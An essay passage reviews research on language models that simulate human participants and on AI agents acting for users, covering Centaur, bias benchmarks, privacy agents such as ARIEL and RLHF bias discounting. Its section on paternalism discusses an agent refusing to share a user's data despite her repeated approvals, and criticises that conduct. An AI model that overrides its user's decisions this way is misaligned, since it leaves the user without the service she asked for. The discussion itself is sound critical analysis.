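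Orr and colleagues also object that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. This overstates the problem, because the extra training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. That is still about ten per choice, but testing on new participants guards against a model that has only memorized people's answers.

A model that lacks human limits can go wrong in an experiment where those limits matter, even if the researcher only wants simulated subjects and might not care about mechanisms. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory, and according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the digits remain in the model's input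 when it answers. Orr and colleagues note that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments. Centaur's choices after reading a description are therefore compared with the choices of people who may have seen pictures or worked against a clock.

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and three general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to look for differences in how they go about a task. On 13 tasks, the models scored about as well as people. A program given only the scores on those tasks could barely tell people from models (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A program given patterns of behavior, such as whether a player repeats a winning choice, did much better (0.88).

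The researchers could test Centaur on only three tasks, including the four card decks and the card sorting with a hidden rule. Its patterns differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the general-purpose models. A detection program mistook 44 percent of Centaur's runs for human ones, compared with at most 20 percent for the general-purpose models. When the researchers trained models directly on the measured patterns, the gap fell to 0.22, but it was 0.66 on tasks the models had not trained for. These patterns are behavior, so they can't show what happens inside the model, but they matter to anyone studying how people decide and not only how well. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in such tests, and two of the four helped to build Centaur.

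Centaur can be useful even if it works nothing like a mind. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of varying reliability. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data much worse than Centaur did, so Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted as well as Centaur. Centaur helped reveal that the first rule had missed something, and the new rule was tested against real people's choices.

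### Telling a model to be biased

Researchers can also simply ask an ordinary model to act like a participant. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tried this with status quo bias, the tendency to stick with a current arrangement. They had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make a choice, such as between teaching jobs at two colleges. Among people who had to imagine already working at College A, 70 percent chose it. Among those who imagined working at College B, 53 percent chose College A. The bias was stronger in a question about a safety budget, and the researchers found none in a question about investments. (Their table of raw choices seems to show a large effect for investments, but the effect size they report makes sense only if two entries are in the wrong place.)

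Pilli and Nallur then gave models each person's demographic details and conversation, and used three prompts to ask them to choose as that person. The table gives the size of the bias in people and in GPT-4.1 after a simple conversation, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to about 3.14 (everyone sticks with the status quo).

| Question | People | Told it is a participant | Told to answer naturally, as a human | Told to be highly biased |
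|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investments | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College jobs | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

When told to be biased, GPT-4.1 showed an enormous bias even about investments. Pilli and Nallur conclude that under the other two prompts it reproduced human biases precisely, on the grounds that it was biased on the same questions as people. But its bias about college jobs was six times as large as people's, roughly what we would see if 99 percent of people chose College A when they worked there and 1 percent did when they didn't. A researcher could use these agents to decide which questions are worth asking people, but using them to decide how many people to recruit would make the real study far too small.

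GPT-4.1 predicted individuals' choices correctly up to 68.5 percent of the time. Replacing everything the person had said with random text made the models' predictions only slightly worse, so the models were mostly predicting what anyone would do, much like the digital twins that needed only demographic data.

### Knowing about errors and making them

Predicting people is a different task from imitating them. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with picking the higher average payoff, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead,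 its answers were closer to what people had done.

Written reasoning raised the correlation between Llama 3 70B's predictions and people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it also raised the average squared error from 0.11 to 0.16. A model that reasons tends to predict that everyone will take the better gamble. If 60 percent of people take it, a prediction of 100 percent identifies the more popular option but has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50 percent has a squared error of only 0.01 but doesn't show which option is more popular.

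People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. In a second task, observers saw someone pick one of several sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers. Liu and colleagues warn that a model can therefore seem human to a casual judge without behaving as people do. Asking people whether a simulated customer is realistic is a poor substitute for comparing its behavior with that of real customers.

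A model can predict human errors without making them. For the 1979 problems, the right prediction is the percentage of people who chose each option, and the consistent choice is the same one in both problems. A model that gives those percentages when asked about people, and chooses consistently when asked for its own choice, gets full marks on both answer keys. The two standards don't conflict here because "What will people do?" is a factual question, and the normative standard for answering it is accuracy.

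A financial adviser can expect clients to panic in a falling market without panicking too. It may be harder for a language model to keep its predictions about people separate from its own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih's models became more loss-averse after reading that people are loss-averse, although the prompt may have encouraged this. A benchmark could test for this effect by asking the same model to predict what people would choose and to make its own choice, in both orders.

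### Questions without an agreed answer

Accuracy is harder to define for a question such as whether a joke is funny. Ying and colleagues argue that it is misguided to assign a single correct label to questions of humor, social appropriateness and moral permissibility, and that a benchmark has to compare models with the spread of human answers. In their test of nine benchmarks, 117 participants rated every possible answer on a slider from 0 to 100 and then rated their confidence.

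On average, people agreed with 69.7 percent of the official labels, but agreement varied widely by type of question. They agreed with 88 percent of the labels on simple ethical questions, 72 percent on moral permissibility, and fewer than half on social support. For example, the official label for the social support item "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

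Many people chose a point near the middle of the scale and said they were confident. They thought a remark was somewhat supportive, rather than being unsure whether it was supportive, and a yes-or-no label can't record that judgment. On some items about irony, people were confident but split between the two ends of the scale, so a majority vote would discard one group's answers. Ying and colleagues also cite evidence that image classifiers trained on the full range of people's labels performed better on unfamiliar images than classifiers trained on the majority's label.

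This is a strong case against the existing labels, but it doesn't show that the questions have no better or worse answers. People also disagree about questions that have correct answers, and nearly all the researchers and students whom Miller and Sanjurjo asked about the coin flips were wrong. Whether a remark was ironic depends on what the speaker meant, and the speaker may be able to tell us. Whether it was supportive depends partly on how it affected the listener. A joke is a better example for Ying and colleagues, since being funny may just mean amusing some audience.

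Moral questions are the most disputed. Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, and a benchmark built from their answers would have penalized a model for condemning it. Anyone who thinks the model would have been right must accept that a majority can be wrong about morality. Popular judgments can still count as evidence. Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel argued in 1984 that a theory of how to distribute goods has to fit people's moral intuitions. On that view, a widespread intuition is a reason to re-examine a theory, just as the fans' belief in the hot hand was a reason to re-examine the statistics.

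### Dividing a treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on questions of fairness where some answers are easier to defend than others. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one example, the participant values all the items at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73. This share is proportional because it is more than a quarter of $236. The division is also envy-free if no pirate would rather have another's items. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others chose whether to swap with another pirate.

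People and models ranked these kinds of division in much the same order, but the models were stricter. Some shares met only a weaker guarantee, for example that the participant would stop envying another pirate if one item were removed from that pirate's pile. People accepted such shares about half the time, most models far less often, and the advanced reasoning models almost never. A stricter standard is not always fairer, because an envy-free division may not exist. If two people want the same diamond and there is nothing else to share, one of them will envy the other. A model that insists on a stronger guarantee can block an agreement that everyone it represents would have accepted.

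The swaps are a better test of whether the majority can be wrong. When a swap that left neither pirate worse off was available, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80 percent of the time. Some people may have preferred a different swap that gained them more at another pirate's expense, and others may not have compared all the numbers. But those who kept a worse pile gave something up without helping anyone. On these questions, a benchmark that rewarded matching people would penalize models for a choice that is easy to defend.

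A substantial share of people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did. Neither being generous nor keeping a fair share is a mistake, so no single answer would work as an answer key, and the spread of human answers is a sensible target for a simulation.

Matching the spread of human answers is still an odd aim for a model that gives advice. If 72 percent of people think an act is permissible, a model that copies them will tell 28 percent of its users, chosen at random, that it isn't. It would be more helpful to tell everyone that people disagree and explain why. Even for simulations, Ying and colleagues recommend that each simulated person be as consistent as a real one, so that the spread comes from differences between people. The sampler from the two 1979 problems doesn't meet this standard, because it makes its two choices independently.

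### Building a human answer key

Disagreement between people limits how well any model can score. Han and colleagues give the example of a question on which three of four people accept their share. A model that always accepts matches 75 percent of individual answers, which is the best possible result. If p is the share of people who give the more popular of two answers, a model that copies the human percentages matches individuals only

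p² + (1 − p)²

of the time.

| People who give the popular answer | Matches if the model always gives it | Matches if the model copies the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Counting matches therefore rewards a model for ignoring the minority. When Han and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4, on the human answers, it improved on some questions mainly by giving the most common answer. The score Binz and colleagues used avoids this problem, because a model that gives the popular answer a probability of 100 percent receives an infinite penalty the first time someone gives a different answer.

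The limit also makes raw scores hard to interpret. The models in the treasure study matched between 55 and 67 percent of individual answers. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, matched 61 percent, and the much smaller Phi-4 matched 67 percent. These scores don't mean that the models misjudged people on all the remaining answers. Han and colleagues recommend reporting the questions on which people agree separately from those on which they don't.

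A benchmark also needs enough people per question. If 70 percent of a population would give a particular answer, the share in a sample of n people will typically be off by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). That is 14 percentage points for 10 people, 5 for 100 and 1.4 for 1,000. Ying and colleagues collected 2,685 responses on 270 items, or about ten per item. That is enough to show that the labels are unreliable overall, but not to measure the spread on any one item. Designers can estimate the best attainable score by splitting the participants in half and checking how well one half predicts the other.

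The participants should also come from the population that the model is meant to represent. Psych-101 draws heavily on rich Western countries, and the treasure study's participants came mostly from the United States and Canada. Designers need to know why people disagree. Some may see the same situation differently, while others may have interpreted an unclear question differently, as many people probably did with the Linda problem. Only the first kind of disagreement is worth reproducing in a model.

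Finally, a model may match people's answers because it has read about the experiment. Pilli and Nallur took their questions from a well-known 1988 study, so GPT-4.1 could have learned from its training text which answer people favor. Ying and colleagues make the same point about a test for children in which Sally leaves a toy, Anne moves it, and the child says where Sally will look. A new version of a task may also be in the training text. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a story about magic carpets that is missing from Psych-101, but other researchers had published it in 2020, before Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model Centaur is built on. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a later study that suggests Centaur was mainly good at memorizing patterns. The safest remedy is to write new questions after the model's training has ended and put them to new people.

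### Reasoning like a thoughtful person

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to be able to build AI systems that match people's reasoning as well as their answers. They argue that many users will not hand over important decisions to a system that reasons in a foreign way, even if it is just as accurate. They surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary systems. The first could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but the second system's reasoning could feel foreign, while the third's mirrored "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

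When told that all three systems were equally accurate, 86.6 percent of participants could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning system. But a clear majority preferred it for only five of the 16 specific uses they were asked about, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. They were least likely to have any preference about uses such as weather forecasting and scheduling meetings.

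The wording makes these results hard to interpret. The survey described one system's reasoning as thoughtful and informed, and another's as foreign, so participants may have wanted good reasoning whether or not it was human. A fairer comparison would add a system that reasons as people typically do, including when they are tired or in a hurry. The phrase "equally accurate" is also unclear for advice on a moral dilemma unless some answers are better than others.

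Few people would choose a system that copies the decisions they make when tired and hurried. Keswani and colleagues want a system to follow reasoning that its users endorse, and their example is a doctor who wants a machine to allocate kidneys as the doctor would when calm and rested. Matching only thoughtful decisions already applies a normative filter, because it excludes some of what people do before the comparison begins. A benchmark designer can apply this filter by giving participants time and information and then accepting whatever they answer. If the designer instead discards answers that don't seem thoughtful, the answer key reflects the designer's own standard.

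People accept some differences in each other's judgment but not others. Keswani and colleagues describe research on military medics, who were willing to let a colleague decide which patients to treat first even if that colleague would accept more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to hand the decision to a colleague who had the common human tendency to favor one's own group.

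## Should an AI that acts for someone copy that person's choices?

When developers build a system to choose things for people, they often train it to predict what those people will do. This works as long as people act the way they want to. But someone who dislikes favoritism in a colleague may also dislike it in their own snap decisions, and may not want a machine to repeat it. A system that predicts this person's behavior perfectly can still serve them badly.

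### The pantry and the radiologist

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner never runs out of milk and discovers new foods they like. But they can't resist Doritos, and used to limit themselves by buying only a few small bags. Because they finish every bag, the pantry orders bigger ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. This happens even though the manufacturer only wants satisfied customers and the pantry correctly predicts what the owner will eat.

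Automating an expert creates a similar problem. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually learns to predict what a radiologist would say about each image, because developers rarely have independent evidence of what was wrong with the patient. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift, so 4 errors in every 100 X-rays could become 5. The algorithm learns from end-of-shift diagnoses too, and its training data typically doesn't include how long the radiologist had been working.

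Kleinberg and colleagues call these inversion problems, where the task is to recover what a person wants or knows from behavior that reflects it imperfectly. They compare this to sonar, which uses the physics of sound to convert an echo's return time into a distance. Inferring what someone wants or knows from their behavior requires a similar conversion, but the psychology behind it is much less exact than the physics of sound.

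Later evidence can sometimes show whether a radiologist was right, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, but no medical test can show how many Doritos a person wants. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and concede that nobody can measure a person's true preferences. Their definition already applies a normative standard, because it treats more deliberate choices as the correct ones.

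### Snap decisions on Facebook

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, while its People You May Know feature suggests new friends. People scroll through posts quickly but give more thought to adding a friend. If algorithms pick up biases from hasty behavior, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with 662 American users, who shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see their friends' posts. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. With 200 users in India, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims and found a gap of 1.11 places. They detected no bias in friend suggestions in either country.

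For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded which posts they had recently reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7 percent of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9 percent of the last ten they had responded to. An algorithm that copied these responses would favor the user's own group more than the user says they want. (People can respond only to posts they see, so Facebook's ranking may have caused part of the last figure.)

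The audit is weaker evidence that haste causes the bias. The two algorithms differ in other ways, too. To measure preferences, the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see a post, but only how familiar they were with a suggested friend. Agan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 981 people chose movies that strangers had recommended, with the strangers' names assigned at random. People favored recommenders from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 points when not. But in a second experiment with 753 white men, the figures were 0.5 and 0.8 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

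Users might also have hidden a preference for their own group when they rated posts. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because when the researchers asked 50 users what the study was about, none mentioned race.

### What does sharing 80 percent of the time reveal?

Researchers who infer preferences from choices usually assume that people pick better options more often, but not always. The standard choice model expresses this with a logistic rule, the same kind of curve that described Qwen3's gambles. If d is how much more utility a person gets from sharing a piece of data than from keeping it private, then

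chance of sharing = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

When the options are equally good, d is 0 and the person shares half the time. They share 73 percent of the time when d is 1 and 95 percent of the time when d is 3.

Suppose a user agrees to 80 percent of the requests she gets for her data. Solving the formula for d gives

d = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

so an agent that took her choices at face value would conclude that she prefers to share. But suppose the box that permits sharing was already ticked each time. If this default pushes her toward sharing by an amount b, the rule becomes

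chance of sharing = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)).

If b is 2, the true difference is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61. She would rather keep her data private, and without the default she would share it only about 35 percent of the time.

| Push from the default (b) | True difference in favor of sharing (d) | Shares with the default | Shares without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 80% | 60% |
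| 2 | −0.61 | 80% | 35% |
| 3 | −1.61 | 80% | 17% |

Her choices fit every row equally well. Watching her answer another thousand requests with the same default would estimate the 80 percent more precisely but would not show which row is true. An agent that shares her data for her does what she wants in the first two rows and the opposite in the last two.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, give a similar example about retirement savings. People save more when the money comes automatically out of future raises than when it comes out of their present income. An algorithm would infer that people like to save if it had data only on the first arrangement, and that they don't if it had data only on the second.

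One remedy is to reverse the default. Suppose the box starts unticked, and this pushes the user toward privacy as strongly as the ticked box pushed her toward sharing. She will still share 80 percent of the time if the first row is true, but only about 7 percent of the time if the third row is.

The gift-card experiment did something like this by varying which card shoppers started with. If holding either card had an equally strong effect, then under the logistic rule about 25 percent of shoppers who started with neither card would choose the anonymous one. The actual figure was 27 or 42 percent, depending on which card they read about first. This is only a rough test, because the rule describes one person and the percentages come from groups. Still, an agent that corrected for the starting card in this way could be quite wrong about how much people value anonymity.

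### Why more behavior isn't enough

Even complete knowledge of someone's behavior would not settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They split the explanation of this behavior into a reward function R, which measures how good each action is for the person, and a planner p, which turns those rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases:

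behavior = p(R).

Any reward function fits any behavior if we choose the right planner. The pantry's owner might be perfectly rational and want exactly what they eat, might want nothing and eat out of habit, or might hate everything they eat and always choose the worst option.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward as a penalty, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

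−p(−R) = p(R).

Every explanation of a person's choices therefore has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite, and which takes hardly any longer to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without fully proving it, that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

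People reject the absurd explanations because of assumptions that they can't have learned from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Reversing the default also relies on one, since the user could in theory want whichever setting is the default. We conclude that the default misled her because we assume that a tick in a box shouldn't change how much privacy she wants.

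With modest assumptions, some evidence is more informative than a longer record of clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicking on an article, with more deliberate ones, such as reading it to the end. A company can also survey a few users and apply the results to similar ones. Agan and colleagues propose using such a survey to predict which kinds of posts people click on more than they want to, then adjusting everyone's rankings accordingly.

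Researchers can also interrupt a habit and see whether it returns. Morewedge and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Afterward, the participants used Facebook 22 percent less than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

### Past choices or written instructions?

A person could also tell an agent what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared this with learning from choices. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only their choices and another received only their instructions. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers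 would compare their choices with the agents'. Any of these decisions, including the agents', could determine a participant's bonus.

The agent that had seen 13 of a person's past choices matched 74 percent of that person's new choices, compared with 71 percent for the agent with written instructions and 65 percent for an agent that knew nothing about the person. An agent that had seen only two past choices did as well as the one with written instructions, if those two came from the harder questions. A standard economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices did as well as the AI, matching 75 percent.

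The averages don't show how much people differed. Past choices worked better for 46 percent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 percent, and there was no difference for the rest. Allais-type choices, which violate the independence axiom, partly explain these differences. Each person had four opportunities to make such choices in the first 13 pairs.

Among people who never showed an Allais-type pattern, the agent with instructions and the agent with past choices matched their choices about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered the match by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to explain how much they dislike risk, while someone who doesn't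 may also have to explain how they treat certainty and small probabilities.

People may also vary in how well they can instruct an agent in general. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes a marketplace experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. An agent that learns from people's choices could help those who write poor instructions, but it will also learn from choices they regret.

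### Does a better match mean better service?

In the 74 percent figure, every difference between an agent and its user counts as the agent's mistake. Suppose a participant would take back 3 of her 13 new choices if she thought them over. An agent that copied her perfectly would score 100 percent but make only 10 choices that she would endorse on reflection. An agent that made all 13 choices she would endorse would serve her better but score only 77 percent, because it would match just 10 of her original choices.

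Ellis and Huang's results about Allais-type choices therefore have two possible explanations. Written instructions may omit real preferences that people find hard to describe, or quirks that people don't want an agent to repeat. We can't assume that all these choices are mistakes, because experiments on reflection gave little evidence that people regard violations of the independence axiom as mistakes. But we can't tell from the match rate which explanation is right.

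Another of Ellis and Huang's tests seems to support the first explanation. Claude wrote instructions based on each person's past choices, and an agent that followed them matched 73 percent of new choices. Better instructions can therefore nearly close the gap. But Claude's instructions could describe a person's quirks as easily as their considered preferences, so the test doesn't show that people would endorse the extra detail.

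Matching a person's choice is better evidence that an agent served them well when one option is clearly better. On the easiest questions, one lottery either had a much higher average payoff or was at least as good in every respect. The agent given past choices matched people on 99 percent of these questions, and the agent given written instructions matched them on 95 percent. Few people would want the worse lottery, so the instructions probably did harm on these questions. When a person finds two lotteries almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the agent picks.

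Participants could also choose which agent to use. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the one that matched them better, which was not significantly more than chance. Yet 82 percent picked an agent they expected to match them at least as well as the other, so most weren't deliberately choosing the worse match. People's choice of agent therefore isn't reliable evidence of which one serves them better either. A more informative test would show people the decisions on which the agents differed, without saying which agent made each one, and ask them after some thought which they would keep.

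An agent given both a person's past choices and their instructions may have to decide which to follow. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent. Someone who writes "don't take risks" after a series of risky choices could therefore get a different decision depending on which model they use.

### Agents that learn from privacy decisions

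An agent that books a table may have to decide whether to give the restaurant the user's phone number. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ARIEL that bases such decisions on the user's earlier ones. If a user has agreed to give a bank her full social security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the bank can have part of the number for the same purpose.

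ARIEL describes each request with the parameters of contextual integrity, such as the type of data, the recipient and the purpose. A language model ranks the possible values for each user, for example from the least to the most sensitive data and from the most to the least trusted recipient. ARIEL then looks for past requests that differ from the new one in at most one respect. An approval carries over to a request that is no more sensitive, and a refusal carries over to one that is no less sensitive. If the past decisions that apply conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. If there is a tie or no past decision applies, ARIEL asks the user.

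The researchers tested ARIEL on surveys in which people had judged whether it was acceptable to share data from smart-home assistants or about students. The system used 60 of each person's earlier judgments to predict 10 others. The table shows how well GPT-5 identified the requests that people approved of. The score, called F1, is high only if the model finds most of the requests a person would approve and rarely approves ones the person would not.

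| Setting | Past judgments in the prompt, all requests | Same method, only requests ARIEL could decide | ARIEL | Requests ARIEL could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 76% |
| Education | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 53% |

Flemings and colleagues emphasize that ARIEL reduces errors by up to 40.6 percent compared with a language model that can also decline to answer. But most of ARIEL's advantage in the table comes from leaving out the requests it can't decide. On the requests it did decide, giving GPT-5 the past judgments worked almost as well. ARIEL mainly helps by identifying requests that are hard to predict, though in the education survey it would have had to refer nearly half the requests to people.

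Individual judgments were much more useful than general norms. GPT-5 scored 27.1 on smart-home approvals when it relied only on its own knowledge of privacy norms. However, some people gave judgments that were hard to reconcile. One person objected to sharing bank details to make transactions but accepted sharing them for no stated purpose. Contradictions like this caused 5 of the 20 errors that the researchers examined.

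The surveys asked people what was acceptable, so ARIEL learned from answers they had at least a moment to consider. In everyday use, it would also learn from permissions people gave because a box was already ticked. Suppose a user accidentally gives a restaurant app access to her exact location. By ARIEL's rules, this approval also covers her approximate location when the same app asks for it for the same purpose. One mistake can therefore lead to further disclosures, even though each step is logical.

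In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent that also checks requests against norms. It would handle routine cookie notices using a profile of the user's motivation and knowledge about privacy. A language model would read each privacy policy to extract what data the website collects and why, and the agent would judge whether that fits the setting and the user's profile. It would refer unclear or risky cases to the user, explain its decisions and let the user override them. If even the minimum consent seemed too risky, it would suggest a different website.

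The norms give the Privacy Guardian a reason to question a user's habit, which ARIEL lacks when the user's past decisions are all consistent. But nobody has tested the design, and its profiles could repeat the mistake it is supposed to prevent. For example, the agent might automatically accept analytics cookies for someone with an "unconcerned" profile, although people who have given up on protecting their privacy can also look unconcerned. Freiberger also notes that the profile is itself sensitive data and should stay on the user's device.

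### Discounting biased feedback

Developers could also try to correct for bias when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually relies on the logistic rule, with an additional number β for how reliably people choose the answer they really prefer:

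chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. If β is close to 0, people choose almost at random whatever the rewards are, so their choice reveals little. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a separate β for each comparison. Another language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

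β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, for example, a choice with a 10 percent chance of being biased gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90 percent chance gets 0.02. Early in training, β works roughly like a weight. If three people choose the biased answer and one doesn't, the three together have a weight of about 0.05, and the one outvotes them.

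The researchers simulated this situation with questions from a test of 29 biases, labeling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training, the model Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. Ordinary training on these labels reduced that share to 1.8 percent, while training with the discount raised it to 67.6 percent. The discount worked far better for biases that the judging model could recognize, and made almost no difference when that model's judgments were close to guesswork.

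This shows that a model can learn the test's answers even when most labels contradict them, but not that the discount recovers what people really want. The labels didn't come from human raters, and the researchers knew in advance which answer to count as unbiased. With real feedback, the judging model has to determine which answer is unbiased, and it may rely on norms as questionable as the answer to the cab problem.

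The method also gives the judging model a lot of power. Suppose it rates each approval by the user who agreed to 80 of 100 requests as 90 percent likely to be biased, and each refusal as 10 percent likely. The 80 approvals then have a total weight of about 1.4, and the 20 refusals about 20. An agent trained on this feedback would learn to refuse, mainly because of how the judging model rated her approvals.

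### Who decides what counts as a bias?

A user may reasonably resent this. It is her data, and she said yes 80 times. An agent that refuses in her name because she supposedly didn't mean those answers has stopped acting for her and is using her account to enforce somebody else's view of how she should live. An assistant who cancelled her grocery order because she would regret it would be overstepping, even if the prediction was right.

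Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the charge of paternalism more serious. Because any behavior is compatible with any set of wants, a designer who is sure that people want privacy can explain every disclosure as a bias. The designer can explain a user's complaints the same way, so nothing the user does could count as evidence that she wanted to disclose the information.

Designers also can't appeal to an agreed standard of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People in the same culture disagree about Allais's problem, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A correction for bias therefore reflects its designer's outlook, including their culture and how the issue was presented to them. A company that applies one correction to millions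 of users imposes that outlook on all of them.

Corrections will not always protect the user either. A company that profits from data could decide that people refuse to share only because refusal is the default, and start sharing on their behalf. The arithmetic would be the same as before with the signs reversed. Even if a designer means well and is right about the bias, people may value making their own decisions more than avoiding mistakes. They can also learn from their mistakes, as participants did after losing money to arbitrage.

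Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that their method reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This reply is weak because psychologists still dispute what many of those experiments show. Even if most people do make a certain mistake, a particular user may not have made it.

A better reply is that copying isn't neutral. Before the pantry arrived, its owner had chosen to buy only small bags. By copying what the owner ate, the pantry undid that decision. The buying and the eating were both the owner's choices, so a designer who wants to respect the owner still has to decide which one the pantry should follow. This doesn't justify replacing the owner's judgment with the designer's, but an agent can't avoid the problem just by following the data.

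### Asking first and keeping options open

The agent can often avoid guessing by asking. The pantry could ask once whether its owner wants larger bags, preferably not when the owner is hungry. Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. If q is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of an interruption, asking is worthwhile when

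q × L > c.

If an interruption takes 10 cents' worth of the user's attention and the agent has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, it should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than 50 cents. This assumes the user's answer is right. A question with a preselected answer could reproduce the same bias, so the agent should describe both options evenly and leave neither selected.

*From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) sets out nine ideas for privacy agents, ranging from tools that users control to fully autonomous ones. The partly autonomous agents need the user's confirmation for key decisions. Other designs help people manage data they have already shared, including one that would apply a user's latest preferences to old data.

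When asking isn't practical, the agent can choose the option that is easier to undo. A user who keeps her data private can usually share it later, but once she has shared it, she may never be able to get it back. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a ticket with an extremely long layover. If the ticket is refundable, the traveler loses only a few minutes. Holding back can also do harm, for example when a hospital needs a patient's records immediately, so an agent can't assume that refusing is always safe.

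Being able to reverse a default also does little good if people never do it, and the gift-card shoppers tended to keep whatever they started with. An agent that sets a cautious default should therefore not treat the user's silence as approval. It can list the decisions it has made and occasionally ask about one. Changing a setting is much better evidence of what the user wants than leaving it alone.

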